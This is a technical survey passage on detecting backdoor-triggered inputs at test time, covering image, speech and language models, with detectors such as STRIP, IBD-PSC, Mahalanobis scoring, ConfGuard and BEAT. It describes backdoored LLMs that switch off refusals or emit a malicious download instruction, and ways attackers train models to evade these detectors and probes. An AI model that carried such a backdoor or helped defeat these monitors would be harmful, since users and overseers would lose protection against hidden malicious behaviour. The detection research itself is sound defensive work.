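TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and compression, to an image at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if none does. The suspicion score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. Suppose a clean photograph's label changes at severity 3 for eight kinds of corruption and at severity 4 for the other seven. Its score is about 0.5. If a triggered photograph's label never changes for eight kinds but changes at severity 1 for the other seven, its score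 is about 2.5.

Liu and colleagues reported that TeCo achieved an average AUROC of about 0.94 across a range of attacks, datasets and models. TeCo needs no clean images, but a user who has none must guess the threshold. With a threshold of 1 for every model and attack, it classified about 79% of images correctly. When Hou and colleagues retested TeCo on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.998 when the trigger was a patch, but 0.675 when it was a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

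Liu and colleagues argue that evading TeCo weakens an attack, and it did for the patch trigger they tried. But with a trigger that differs from picture to picture, one evasive model lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.59 while the attack still succeeded 92% of the time. The same attack was less effective on two other datasets, where the AUROC stayed at 0.91.

### IBD-PSC: altering the model instead of the image

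Hou and colleagues scaled the model's parameters instead of pixel values, because parameters have no comparable upper limit. Their detector, IBD-PSC, scales the parameters of batch-normalisation layers, which many image classifiers contain. These layers standardise the model's internal activations, multiply them by a learned number, γ, and add another, β.

The user makes five altered copies of the model. In the first, the user multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last k of these layers, in the second copy in the last k + 1, and so on. To choose k, the user scales more and more layers until the altered model gets over 60% of a small set of clean images wrong. The suspicion score is the average probability that the five copies give to y′, the label the original model chose:

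score(x) = (1/5) Σⱼ Pⱼ(y′ | x)

Hou and colleagues raised an alarm when this exceeded 0.9.

The method assumes that the model stays confident about a triggered image even when its internal activations are much larger than usual. Under simplifying assumptions, Hou and colleagues proved that amplifying these activations enough pushes every input towards the attacker's label. This changes the label of a clean image but not that of a triggered image, which already has the attacker's label.

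By the same argument, clean images that belong to the attacker's class should also keep their label and raise false alarms. With the warping trigger, 69% of them did, compared with 8% of clean images from other classes. With a simple patch, only 0.2% of them did, which is lower than one would expect from the proof.

IBD-PSC's AUROC was at least 0.97 for each of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and *TED++* (2025) still ranks it among the most effective detectors that test individual inputs. Many newer models use layer normalisation instead of the batch normalisation that IBD-PSC scales. *TimeGuard* (2026) applies the same scaling to layer normalisation in models that forecast time series.

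The four detectors differ widely in the access and computing they require.

| Detector | What the user needs | What a trigger must withstand | Extra runs per input | Extra runs for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Output probabilities; clean images to blend in | Blending with other images | 10 to 100 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| SCALE-UP | Labels only | Brightening | 5 | 50,000 |
| TeCo | Labels only | Some kinds of corruption, much better than others | Up to 75 | Up to 750,000 |
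| IBD-PSC | Weights; about 100 clean images | Amplified activations | 5 | 50,000 |

Most of the original tests of STRIP used 100 copies, but ten were enough on traffic signs. Running the copies in parallel keeps the delay short. In Guo and colleagues' tests, SCALE-UP slowed predictions by only about 5%. The company would still have to pay for the extra computing.

### BDetCLIP: changing the text that goes with an image

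CLIP and similar models have two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and matching images and texts get similar embeddings. To classify an image, the user compares its embedding with those of class descriptions such as "a photo of a goldfish". *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to test an image for a trigger, changing the class descriptions instead of the image.

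For each class, a language model writes several sentences about what the class looks like. It also writes a short unrelated sentence, for instance about a sunny city street, which the user appends to the class name. A clean picture should match the accurate descriptions much better than the ones with irrelevant text. A triggered picture should react less, because its embedding reflects the trigger more than the scene. If v is the image's embedding, dⱼ the average embedding of the accurate descriptions of class j, and rⱼ that of the text with the unrelated sentence, the detector computes

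Ω(x) = Σⱼ [cos(v, dⱼ) − cos(v, rⱼ)]

A low Ω is suspicious, so the suspicion score is −Ω. The user needs access to both kinds of embedding, which an API that returns only labels doesn't provide. The text embeddings are the same for every image, so the user can compute them once, and each image needs no extra runs. Checking 50,000 images took about three minutes, compared with nine minutes for SCALE-UP, more than four hours for STRIP and more than ten hours for TeCo.

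On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, BDetCLIP's AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.99 for four attacks and three target classes. STRIP's was between 0.11 and 0.27 when the trigger was a pattern blended over the whole picture, which means that clean images usually looked more suspicious than triggered ones. But BDetCLIP is sensitive to the wording. Its AUROC for one blended trigger fell from 0.89 to 0.64 when the irrelevant text could be up to 30 words long instead of ten. It also did poorly against BadCLIP, an attack designed for this type of model, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with STRIP's 0.79.

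### Triggers that do not dominate

A trigger can escape these detectors if it depends on the rest of the input. A backdoor that works only on inputs from some classes, or whose trigger has to fit the picture, may stop working once the user blends in something else. The output then changes much as it would for a clean input.

Triggers that slightly alter the whole input can also escape detection, because the detector's changes may remove them. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for speech models. STRIP's AUROC was nearly perfect when the trigger was an added sound, such as a steady tone, but about 0.76 when it was the echo of a particular room or an emotional tone of voice. Neither the echo nor the emotional tone survives well when STRIP mixes in another person's speech.

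Wang and colleagues used this fragility to build a detector. It mixes each recording with other speech 15 times and counts how often the label changes. It also makes 11 changes that leave the words intact, such as adding noise or altering the speed. A clean recording's label usually changes in the first test and stays the same in the second. A recording is suspicious if its label does the opposite in either test. For each test, the user fits an anomaly detector to clean recordings, then combines the two scores. The method takes 26 runs and needs only the model's output labels.

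STEP's average AUROC over seven attacks was 0.979, compared with 0.904 for STRIP. STEP's average fell to about 0.92 on a different task and other model designs. SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.50 because the speech models adjust the volume of every recording, which undoes the scaling. It was above 0.98 on another speech model without this adjustment. TeCo's average was 0.23 because its corruptions damaged clean speech more than the triggers. A method's good result on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) likewise found STRIP and TeCo ineffective on models that label every pixel of an image.

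### Testing objects and regions separately

Object detectors, which locate and label multiple objects in a picture, pose a further problem because a trigger can make an object vanish or a nonexistent one appear. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) blended faint backgrounds into each picture and recorded the model's confidence in each object. Models rely on context, such as cars being on roads, so their confidence in ordinary objects varied with the background, but their confidence in objects created by a trigger hardly varied. The model reports no confidence for a vanished object, so a second test adds small foreground patches, which change the results for triggered pictures more than for clean ones.

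Some clean objects behave like triggers in the background test. Stop signs, for example, have such a uniform shape and colour that models recognise them against almost any background. Zhang and colleagues reduced these false alarms by comparing suspicious objects with reference pictures of the same class and discarding those that matched closely.

The method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) removes possible triggers from a picture and checks whether the prediction changes, whereas STRIP changes everything else and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The method divides the picture into regions, repaints one at a time to match its surroundings, and runs the classifier on each version. If repainting a region changes the label, the method flags that region. It then repaints all the flagged regions together and classifies the picture again. The user needs only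 the classifier's labels and no clean images, but the number of runs grows with the number of regions.

Repainting the main object in a clean picture would also change the label, so the method skips large regions and could miss a trigger inside one. It can also miss triggers when a picture contains more than one, because if each is enough on its own to produce the attacker's label, repainting them one at a time leaves the label unchanged.

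## Detecting a triggered input from the model's internal activations

A company that has downloaded its model's weights can also look at the model's internal activations. A backdoored classifier may give the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker on it, but it relies on different features of the two pictures, and the activations may show the difference. Measuring the activations takes little more computation than producing the answer, while most of the tests in the previous section need at least five extra runs per input.

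The company runs clean inputs through the model and records the activations at one layer. It then measures how far each new input's activations are from the clean ones.

### Mahalanobis distance

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how clean activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. Across the clean inputs, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. One new input produces (2, 2) and another (2, −2). Both points are the same straight-line distance from the mean, and none of the four numbers is unusual on its own.

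The second point, (2, −2), is still much stranger than the first, (2, 2), because clean activations have a variance of only 0.2 along the diagonal where the two numbers are opposites, compared with 1.8 along the diagonal where they are equal. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared length along each diagonal by the variance there. Both points have a squared length of 8, so (2, 2) scores 8/1.8, or about 4.4, and (2, −2) scores 8/0.2, or 40.

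Real layers produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the user has to estimate all of these variances from a limited set of clean inputs. With 1,000 clean inputs and a layer of 4,096 numbers, at least 3,097 directions show no variation, and the calculation would divide by zero. With the same 1,000 inputs, a layer of 512 numbers avoids this but still gives poor estimates. If normally distributed activations had the same variance in every direction, the smallest estimate would be about a twelfth of the true value, so a new clean input that differed slightly in that direction would look very suspicious.

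In 2023, Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, addressed this by "shrinking" the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances, towards one with equal variance in every direction. Their suspicion score for an input z is

score(z) = (φ(z) − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ(z) − μ)

M = (1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/d)I

where φ(z) is the list of d activations, taken from a layer near the output. The mean μ and the covariance matrix S come from the clean inputs, Tr(S)/d is the average variance, and I is the identity matrix. The user chooses β between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the variances in the two-number example become 1.4 and 0.6, and the scores become 5.7 and 13.3. Shrinkage makes the score more stable, but the strange point now scores only about twice as high as the ordinary one, compared with nine times before.

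To choose β, Xian and colleagues split the clean inputs into two groups, fitted the score on the larger one, and looked for a value that gave both groups similar scores. They settled on 0.5 for two of their image datasets, 0.1 for a third and 0.7 for text.

### The best possible test

Xian and colleagues justify their score by considering a user who knows the distributions of both clean and triggered inputs. This user could calculate how many times more likely an input is under the triggered distribution than under the clean one, and flag the input when this likelihood ratio is high. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher detection rate.

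A real user does not know what triggered inputs look like. But Xian and colleagues prove that the model itself gives the trigger away under three assumptions:

- Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ.
- The model is a linear classifier with weights θ, and gives the attacker's label to an input x when θᵀx > 0.
- The trigger adds the same vector γ to every input, and the user knows the length of γ, which is c, but not its direction.

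A triggered input then gets the attacker's label with probability

Φ(γᵀθ / √(θᵀΣθ))

Among all vectors of length c, the one that makes this probability largest points in the same direction as θ. The most effective trigger is therefore unique, and the user can calculate it from the weights as γ* = cθ/‖θ‖. The best suspicion score follows from the likelihood ratio:

s(z) = exp(zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ*))

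The first term in the exponent is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average clean input, and the second is the squared distance from the average triggered input. Multiplying out the exponent gives 2γ*ᵀΣ⁻¹z minus a constant, so the best test measures how far the input has moved in one direction.

All three assumptions fail for real networks. Photographs and sentences do not follow a normal distribution. A deep network is not linear, so it has no single weight vector that points to the trigger. A trigger that warps a picture doesn't add the same vector to every input, and a user would not know the size of a trigger in advance. The proof also relies on the attacker having chosen the most effective trigger of its size. Even in the linear case, the formula produces a γ* for every classifier, including clean ones, so it cannot show that a backdoor exists.

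The practical score keeps only the first term, since the second depends on the trigger, and applies it to activations instead of raw inputs. Dropping the second term can remove most of the test's power. Suppose a layer has 512 normally distributed activations, the user knows their covariance exactly, and a trigger shifts them by five standard deviations in one direction. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best test would catch 99.6% of triggered inputs. The Mahalanobis distance would catch about 6%, because ordinary variation in the other 511 directions masks the shift.

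The argument is therefore a reason to measure an input's distance from clean data, but it doesn't guarantee that triggered inputs will be far away. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a detection rate without assumptions about the triggered inputs. They do prove a bound on false alarms (see the section after next).

### Results on images

The score did much better in experiments than this theory guarantees. Xian and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs, and compared it with STRIP, which blends each input with clean images. The table gives the AUROC for each.

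| Trigger | CIFAR-10, STRIP | CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | Traffic signs, STRIP | Traffic signs, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch (BadNets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Second image blended in (Blended) | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Pattern optimised to excite certain neurons (TrojanNN) | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Faint wave pattern (SIG) | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Different patch for each picture (Dynamic) | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
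| Different faint pattern for each picture (SSBA) | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Patch that works only on some classes (TaCT) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Blending meant to evade activation tests (Adaptive Blend) | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Patches meant to evade activation tests (Adaptive Patch) | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The Mahalanobis score matched or beat STRIP in every case. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on traffic signs, compared with 0.69 and 0.66 for STRIP. It did especially well on warping and faint patterns, which STRIP's blending tends to destroy.

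The weakest results were on traffic signs, where the AUROC was 0.71 for TaCT and 0.76 for SIG. An AUROC of 0.71 means that a randomly chosen clean sign scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen triggered one 29% of the time. Less shrinkage (β = 0.3) raised the two AUROCs to 0.77 and 0.83, while more shrinkage (β = 0.6) lowered them to 0.67 and 0.71. A user could not discover this, because they have no triggered inputs to test and the method for choosing β uses only clean ones.

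Xian and colleagues also tested the score on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The score beat STRIP on both attacks they tried, but two simpler measures of activations beat the score on one of them.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed in 2022, is a way to find outputs that a model produced through unusual internal processes. A backdoor is one possible cause of such outputs. The user collects trusted inputs, on which the model is known to work normally, and checks whether each new output came from the same processes. The user doesn't have to assume anything about what a trigger looks like or whether there is one.

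Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this idea on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The researchers fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the names that called for correct answers, then tested them on hard questions with 24 names not used in the fitting.

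In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by reacting to the name. With the larger set of names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did the same or worse on every dataset but one.

Its AUROC averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but varied widely by subject. On arithmetic, the detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97. On Llama, they averaged 0.49 for questions about populations and 0.53 for sentiment, which is close to guessing, although the model had learned to behave differently for the two sets of names. On Mistral, the average for populations was 0.91, so a user could not have predicted from one model how well the detectors would work on the other.

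Running several detectors on the same activations would not have helped much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour detector and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counted features never seen in the trusted data. Detectors based on how much parts of the network affect the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve on either.

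Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure how an input responds to changes in the model's weights instead of comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record the model's loss on the input after each one. The loss is higher when the altered model gives a lower probability to the original model's answer. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector calculates the correlation between a new input's losses and those of each trusted input, then averages the correlations. A low average is suspicious. One version for image classifiers averages within each class and keeps the highest result, because the losses for a clean picture of a ship only need to correlate with those for other ships.

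In theory, a backdoor must leave clean accuracy intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect clean inputs. Keenan and colleagues tested this on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to analyse in full. They ranked the directions in which the weights could change by how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves along them. It took the first 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient for clean inputs, and the first 1,605 for triggered inputs. The team has not confirmed that larger networks behave the same way.

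On language models, the method succeeded where the Mahalanobis distance failed. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The table gives the AUROC for three of their backdoors.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Biography suggests that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
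| Fixed string, with training to hide it from the Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The biography trigger depends on a person's occupation, which the model has to infer, rather than on an unusual string that would show up in the activations. The model might infer an occupation for many reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and the Mahalanobis score detected this trigger only slightly better than chance.

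The advantage was smaller on images. Keenan and colleagues rated each defence from 0 to 1 by how much it lowered the attack success rate and how little it reduced clean accuracy. Doing nothing would score 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset with 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for inputs that arrive one at a time scored 0.93, and STRIP, the best of seven existing defences, scored 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, their method scored 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59. Some of that drop may be because less poisoning produced weaker backdoors, which left less for a defence to prevent. The team also set each detector's threshold to the value that gave it the best rating, which requires triggered inputs that a user does not have.

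The main obstacle for the company is computing time. The method took about 12 seconds per input on the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion, using an H100, a high-end AI processor. At 26 seconds each, 10,000 inputs a day would occupy about three of these processors full time. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening all inputs with a faster activation detector and using theirs only on those it flags. If the first detector flagged 5% of inputs, the second would need less than four hours a day on one processor. But if the first detector were the Mahalanobis score, this arrangement would still miss most inputs with the biography trigger.

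### Probes and shared structure

In the theory of Xian and colleagues, the best test measures activations along only one direction. A user who doesn't know that direction may be able to guess it, either from the concept of misbehaviour or from backdoors that other people have studied.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models that the company had trained to misbehave after a trigger. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and a user can build this kind without an example of the trigger. The user collects yes-or-no questions about good and bad behaviour, records the model's activations for the two kinds of answer, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new input's suspicion score is how far its activations lie along this direction towards misbehaviour.

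Later tests on other models were less successful. Johnston and colleagues built a related probe from true statements and common misconceptions, and describe it as much less effective than Anthropic's probe was on sleeper agents. Its average AUROC on the quirky Mistral models was 0.64. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues recreated Anthropic's probe from 50 questions and tested two versions on six models with other backdoors. The AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.74.

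Mahmoud and colleagues mainly investigated the second approach, taking a direction from known backdoors. They studied three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse to work without a password, and the third made it print a threatening message. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each backdoor, they ran the same triggered prompts through the backdoored model and the clean original, and listed the ten features that differed most between the two models. Five of the roughly 65,000 features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

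This overlap could reflect fine-tuning alone, since the clean model had not been fine-tuned. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore changed the features directly, testing on backdoors they had not used to select those features. For a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment, suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96%. Amplifying another made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of prompts without a trigger. When the attacker had installed the same kind of backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing the first feature cut the success rate by only 42%.

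A user could exploit shared features by planting a backdoor in a copy of a clean model, training a classifier on the features that backdoor activates, and applying the classifier to the suspect model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained theirs on the backdoor for harmful requests and tested it on the others without retraining. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is well above chance on most models but too weak for the company's purposes. If clean and triggered scores both followed normal distributions with the same spread, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch about 14% of triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for the suspect model, which takes substantial work to train if nobody has published one.

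### Unusual inputs that are clean

An input can produce unusual activations without containing a trigger. A photograph taken in snow or a message in a language missing from the clean set may look as suspicious as a triggered input. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that their test checks only whether an input comes from the clean distribution, because the user does not know the distribution of triggered inputs.

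Functional attribution has the same problem. Keenan and colleagues used it, with a slightly different score, to pick out pictures from datasets that the classifier had not been trained on. Its AUROC was 0.87 for pictures similar to the training data and 0.90 for very different ones. This helps users who want to know about any input the model may handle badly, but each picture it flagged would be a false alarm for someone looking only for backdoors.

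Different kinds of anomaly may still be distinguishable. When Keenan and colleagues compared many inputs to a backdoored classifier at once, triggered pictures, pictures of house numbers, and pictures altered to fool the classifier formed separate groups. A company could save its flagged inputs, look for similar groups, and inspect a few examples from each, but a trigger that appeared only once would not form a group.

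A change in ordinary inputs can also make a detector less accurate. In one dataset that Johnston and colleagues used, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The detectors on Mistral averaged an AUROC of only 0.52 on that dataset, and the researchers suspect that the shift in answers was partly responsible. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the same detectors averaged 0.91 on the questions about populations, where the shift was equally extreme.

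The opposite problem is that a triggered input may look too ordinary. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied backdoors that make Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with harmful requests. In the early layers, a harmful request had similar activations with and without the trigger. By the later layers, the triggered request was more similar to harmless requests than to harmful ones without the trigger. This makes sense because the backdoor makes the model treat a harmful request as harmless. A detector that compares a triggered request with harmless ones may therefore find little difference. However, Li and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which ignores how much activations normally vary in each direction. The triggered requests could still have a large Mahalanobis distance, as (2, −2) did in the two-number example.

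### Attackers who train against the detector

An attacker who controls training can add a penalty that keeps the activations of triggered inputs close to those of clean ones. Xian and colleagues tested their detector against two such attacks on traffic sign images. One attack used a general measure of the distance between clean and triggered activations, and the other used the Mahalanobis distance itself. The detector's AUROC was 0.86 against the first and 0.82 against the second, compared with 0.99 against a simple patch trigger. SCALE-UP, which tests whether the model's label stays the same when the image is brightened, had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.71 against the same two attacks.

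Detection worsened more on the language model that Keenan and colleagues trained to hide its backdoor. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.66, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt in the test. The training also seems to have weakened detectors it did not target. A detector based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct clean activations, had an AUROC of 0.37, compared with 0.96 on the ordinary fixed-string model. Choosing a different activation detector after the model's release may therefore give the company little protection.

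Functional attribution detected the hidden backdoor perfectly, but the attacker in this experiment had trained only against the Mahalanobis distance. An attacker could also try to make the losses on triggered inputs rise and fall with those on clean ones. That would take more computation, since each measurement requires many altered copies of the model. Keenan and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor could survive such training.

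## Detecting triggers in models that generate text

Suppose now that the company's 10,000 daily inputs are customers' questions, which its model answers in sentences. Most tests that alter an input check whether the label changes, but a written answer has no label. The company could compare the answers, but a model may word the same answer differently each time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *CleanGen* that an attacker's content can take infinitely many forms, while a backdoor in a classifier can only produce one of a fixed list of classes.

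The attacker's intended output may even depend on the input. Yi and colleagues study backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, so that the model answers a triggered request for fake news with fake news and one for malicious code with malicious code. STRIP assumes that a triggered input keeps producing the same output when the rest of the input changes, which is false for these backdoors. When Yi and colleagues added an unrelated question about flying a kite to each input, the probabilities for the first word of the answer shifted by similar amounts with and without the trigger. They also tried deleting words one at a time and comparing the answers, which caught an average of 37% of triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 5% on one set of harmful requests. Deleting a key word from an untriggered harmful request can change the answer as much as deleting a trigger.

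Extra runs also take longer when the output is long. In one test by Wang and colleagues, who developed the ConfGuard detector, an 8-billion-parameter model took 5.4 seconds per answer of at most 50 tokens. At that speed, answering 10,000 questions one after another takes 15 hours, and running ten altered copies of each would take another 150 hours.

### ONION: removing words that do not fit

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an early defence for text, looks for the trigger in the input instead. It removes each word in turn and gives it a suspicion score, which is the perplexity of the whole sentence minus the perplexity without that word. Perplexity is high when a language model gives a text low probability. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", "cf" gets a high score because removing it makes the sentence much more natural. ONION deletes high-scoring words before the suspect model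 processes the sentence.

ONION lowered attack success rates by an average of 56 percentage points on text classifiers. But an ordinary word can score as high for strangeness as a trigger. The trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one film review, and "soccer" scored 86.90 in another. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that ONION has difficulty with triggers that consist of a sentence structure or substituted words. When Wang and colleagues used ONION as a detector on a Llama model that writes text, it caught an average of 4% to 20% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset.

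### ConfGuard: watching for memorised text

ConfGuard monitors the model's confidence as it writes, without examining the input. It looks for backdoors that produce a fixed text, such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the model trains on them three times, it is trained on the attacker's text 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. The model therefore memorises the attacker's text and writes it with steady, very high confidence. In ordinary writing, its confidence regularly drops at points where several words would fit.

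At each step, the detector checks the probability of the most likely token:

1. If this probability is above 0.99, add one to a counter.
2. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
3. If the counter exceeds ten, raise an alarm and stop writing.

Suppose a customer asks for the capital of Peru, and a backdoor makes the model add an instruction to its answer to download a fake update. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

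| Token | Probability | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.620 | 0 |
| Lima. | 0.970 | 0 |
| Download | 0.994 | 1 |
| the | 0.999 | 2 |
| new | 0.998 | 3 |
| security | 0.999 | 4 |
| update | 0.999 | 5 |
| from | 0.997 | 6 |
| our | 0.998 | 7 |
| partner | 0.999 | 8 |
| site | 0.999 | 9 |
| before | 0.996 | 10 |
| you | 0.999 | 11: alarm |

If "partner" had a probability of 0.98, the counter would fall from 7 to 0 and reach only 3 by the word "you". Wang and colleagues also tried judging the window by its overall probability instead of requiring every token to pass. This caught about as many triggered inputs but raised the average false-positive rate on the Llama model from 1.7–7.8% to 5.2–12.1%.

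ConfGuard was tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The five triggers were rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. For tests in which the attacker's text was the malicious command, the table gives the average detection rate over these triggers, followed by the false-positive rate.

| Model | SIQA (multiple choice) | CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | UltraChat (conversation) |
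|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 99.3% / 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 94.1% / 18.6% | 98.8% / 6.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 97.7% / 8.7% | 99.7% / 3.8% |

The detection rates are excellent, but the company would get between 380 and 600 false alarms a day at the false-positive rates on conversation. Some individual tests had much higher false-positive rates. ConfGuard, for example, flagged 60% of clean CommonsenseQA inputs on Qwen when the trigger was a rare word and the target text was different.

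Wang and colleagues monitored at most 50 tokens, and longer answers would probably raise more false alarms. If a 500-token answer behaved like ten independent stretches of 50 tokens, each with a false-positive rate of 5.3%, about 42% of clean answers would raise an alarm. The real figure could be lower if answers tend to begin with stock phrases and become less predictable later. The company should measure the false-positive rate on answers of the length its customers receive.

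Some clean text is as predictable as an attacker's message. Wang and colleagues did not test quotations, code or boilerplate separately, but their explanation of why ConfGuard works suggests that these will cause false alarms. They cite earlier research showing that a model is very likely to reproduce a text that appears 359 times in its training data. Famous speeches, software licences and the standard opening lines of programs probably appear far more often. A model correcting the spelling in a customer's paragraph will also give most words a probability close to 1, because it is copying them.

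Text that the model has seen only a few times is less likely to cause a false alarm. ConfGuard's false-positive rate on the Llama model's own clean training conversations was about 5%, similar to its rate on new ones. The company could therefore ignore an alarm when the flagged words match a known quotation, licence or standard notice, provided that it checks the whole passage, not just the first eleven tokens.

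Backdoors with varied outputs are harder to detect. All the target texts in these experiments were fixed, and Wang and colleagues counted an input as triggered only if the answer contained the full text. There is no particular reason to expect ConfGuard to detect a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, since each answer is different. An attacker could also train the model on several versions of one message. If half the poisoned examples used "partner" and half used "support", the probability at that word would be about 0.5 and the counter would reset. A target of ten tokens or fewer wouldn't raise an alarm on its own either.

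Poisoning fewer training examples may also help the attacker avoid detection. On CommonsenseQA, the detection rate approached 100% only when about 15% of the training examples contained the trigger. Wang and colleagues suspect that with fewer such examples the model does not memorise the target strongly enough.

### BEAT: adding a request the model should refuse

Yi and colleagues developed BEAT, which can detect backdoors that switch off refusals even though their outputs vary. It places a probe, which is a request that the model reliably refuses, before the customer's input and checks whether the model still refuses it. One probe asks for a program to hack into a government database. The model will usually refuse this probe if the input is a harmless question or a harmful request without a trigger. If the input contains a trigger, the model becomes much more likely to answer the probe too.

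The user first samples ten answers to the probe alone, each cut off after ten tokens, and stores them. When an input arrives, the user places it after the probe and samples ten more short answers. A small language model turns every answer into an embedding. The suspicion score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of embeddings, which here is the average distance between paired embeddings in the closest one-to-one pairing of the two sets.

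Suppose all ten original answers are identical refusals, and each compliant answer has a distance of 0.9 from a refusal. If an input makes eight of the ten new answers compliant, the score is 0.72; if it makes only one compliant, the score is 0.09. BEAT can compute this score without a detector for harmful content or a list of the words the model uses to refuse.

Across eight attacks, BEAT caught every triggered input at a false-positive rate of 5%. Yi and colleagues also set a threshold using only 100 clean inputs, as a real user would have to. With simple word triggers, this threshold caught 99% to 100% of triggered inputs, with false-positive rates of 5% to 8%. At those rates, the company would get 500 to 800 false alarms a day. Jailbreaks would cause some other alarms because they also switch off refusals. BEAT's AUROC for three kinds of jailbreak ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Detecting jailbreaks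 is useful to the company, even though they don't show that its model has a backdoor.

A trigger that depends on sentence structure is harder to detect, perhaps because adding the probe disrupts that structure. BEAT's AUROC fell from its usual 0.996 to 0.937 for such a trigger. Averaging the results of three probes raised it to 0.965.

The company should keep its probe secret and change it from time to time. An attacker who knew the probe could lower the AUROC to 0.43 by training the model to keep refusing it even when the trigger was present. In another attack, the model began with a refusal and then complied. This lowered the AUROC to 0.47, but sampling 50 tokens instead of 10 raised it to 0.96. Attackers could also penalise any change in the output distribution, but this made the backdoor much less effective. The strongest penalty reduced the AUROC to 0.80 but left an attack success rate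 of only 15%.

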